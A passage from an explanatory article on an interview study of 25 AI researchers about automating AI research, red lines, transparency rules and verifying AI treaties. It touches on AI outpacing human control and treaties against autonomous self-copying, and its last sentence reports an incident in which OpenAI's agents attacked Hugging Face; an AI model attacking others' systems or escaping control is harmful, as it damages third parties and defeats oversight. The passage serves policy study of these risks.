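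Field therefore wants the US government to fund research on verifying AI treaties, including ways to tell whether a developer has halted a training run. The technical infrastructure for this does not yet exist at scale. In the meantime, requiring approval only for large steps would limit the damage from competition, since a three-day decision every four weeks delays work far less than stopping at every experiment. Even so, a company in a close race might decide that an 11% delay was too much.

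### What 25 AI researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about these issues in August and September 2025, out of 182 people they invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine came from universities, three from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. In the optional last question on governance, the interviewers asked about a treaty against AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously, and they brought up the Beijing statement where it was relevant.

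| View | Number of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical limits give reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Whoever gets there first could gain too much power | 6 |

Many interviewees must have held both views, since 20 and 16 add up to more than 25. The views are compatible, because someone can doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely and still consider it one of the most serious risks. Researchers at leading companies were more likely to see a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

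The interviewees were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. One nonprofit researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it matches the risk people care about. A researcher at a leading company thought that getting developers to prove their compliance would be "a nightmare". Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former employee of a leading company compared red lines to a supervisor who is as dumb as possible but also the most trustworthy, which is a fair description of their appeal, since a simple rule is hard to argue around.

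Almost all the interviewees favored some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research a company has automated or more information about its internal models. Transparency matters more because, of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best AI research models to themselves and only four expected a public release. Field and colleagues conclude that researchers prefer transparency to red lines, but only five interviewees clearly stated that preference, and the rest may well have wanted both. A government could require companies to report on automated research and also ban some forms of it, and would need the reports to enforce the ban.

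The sample is small and not random. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and some came through the researchers' own contacts or a program that trains AI safety researchers, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude helped classify the views on risk and red lines. The interviews took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some of the 25 interviewees may have changed their minds about red lines since then.
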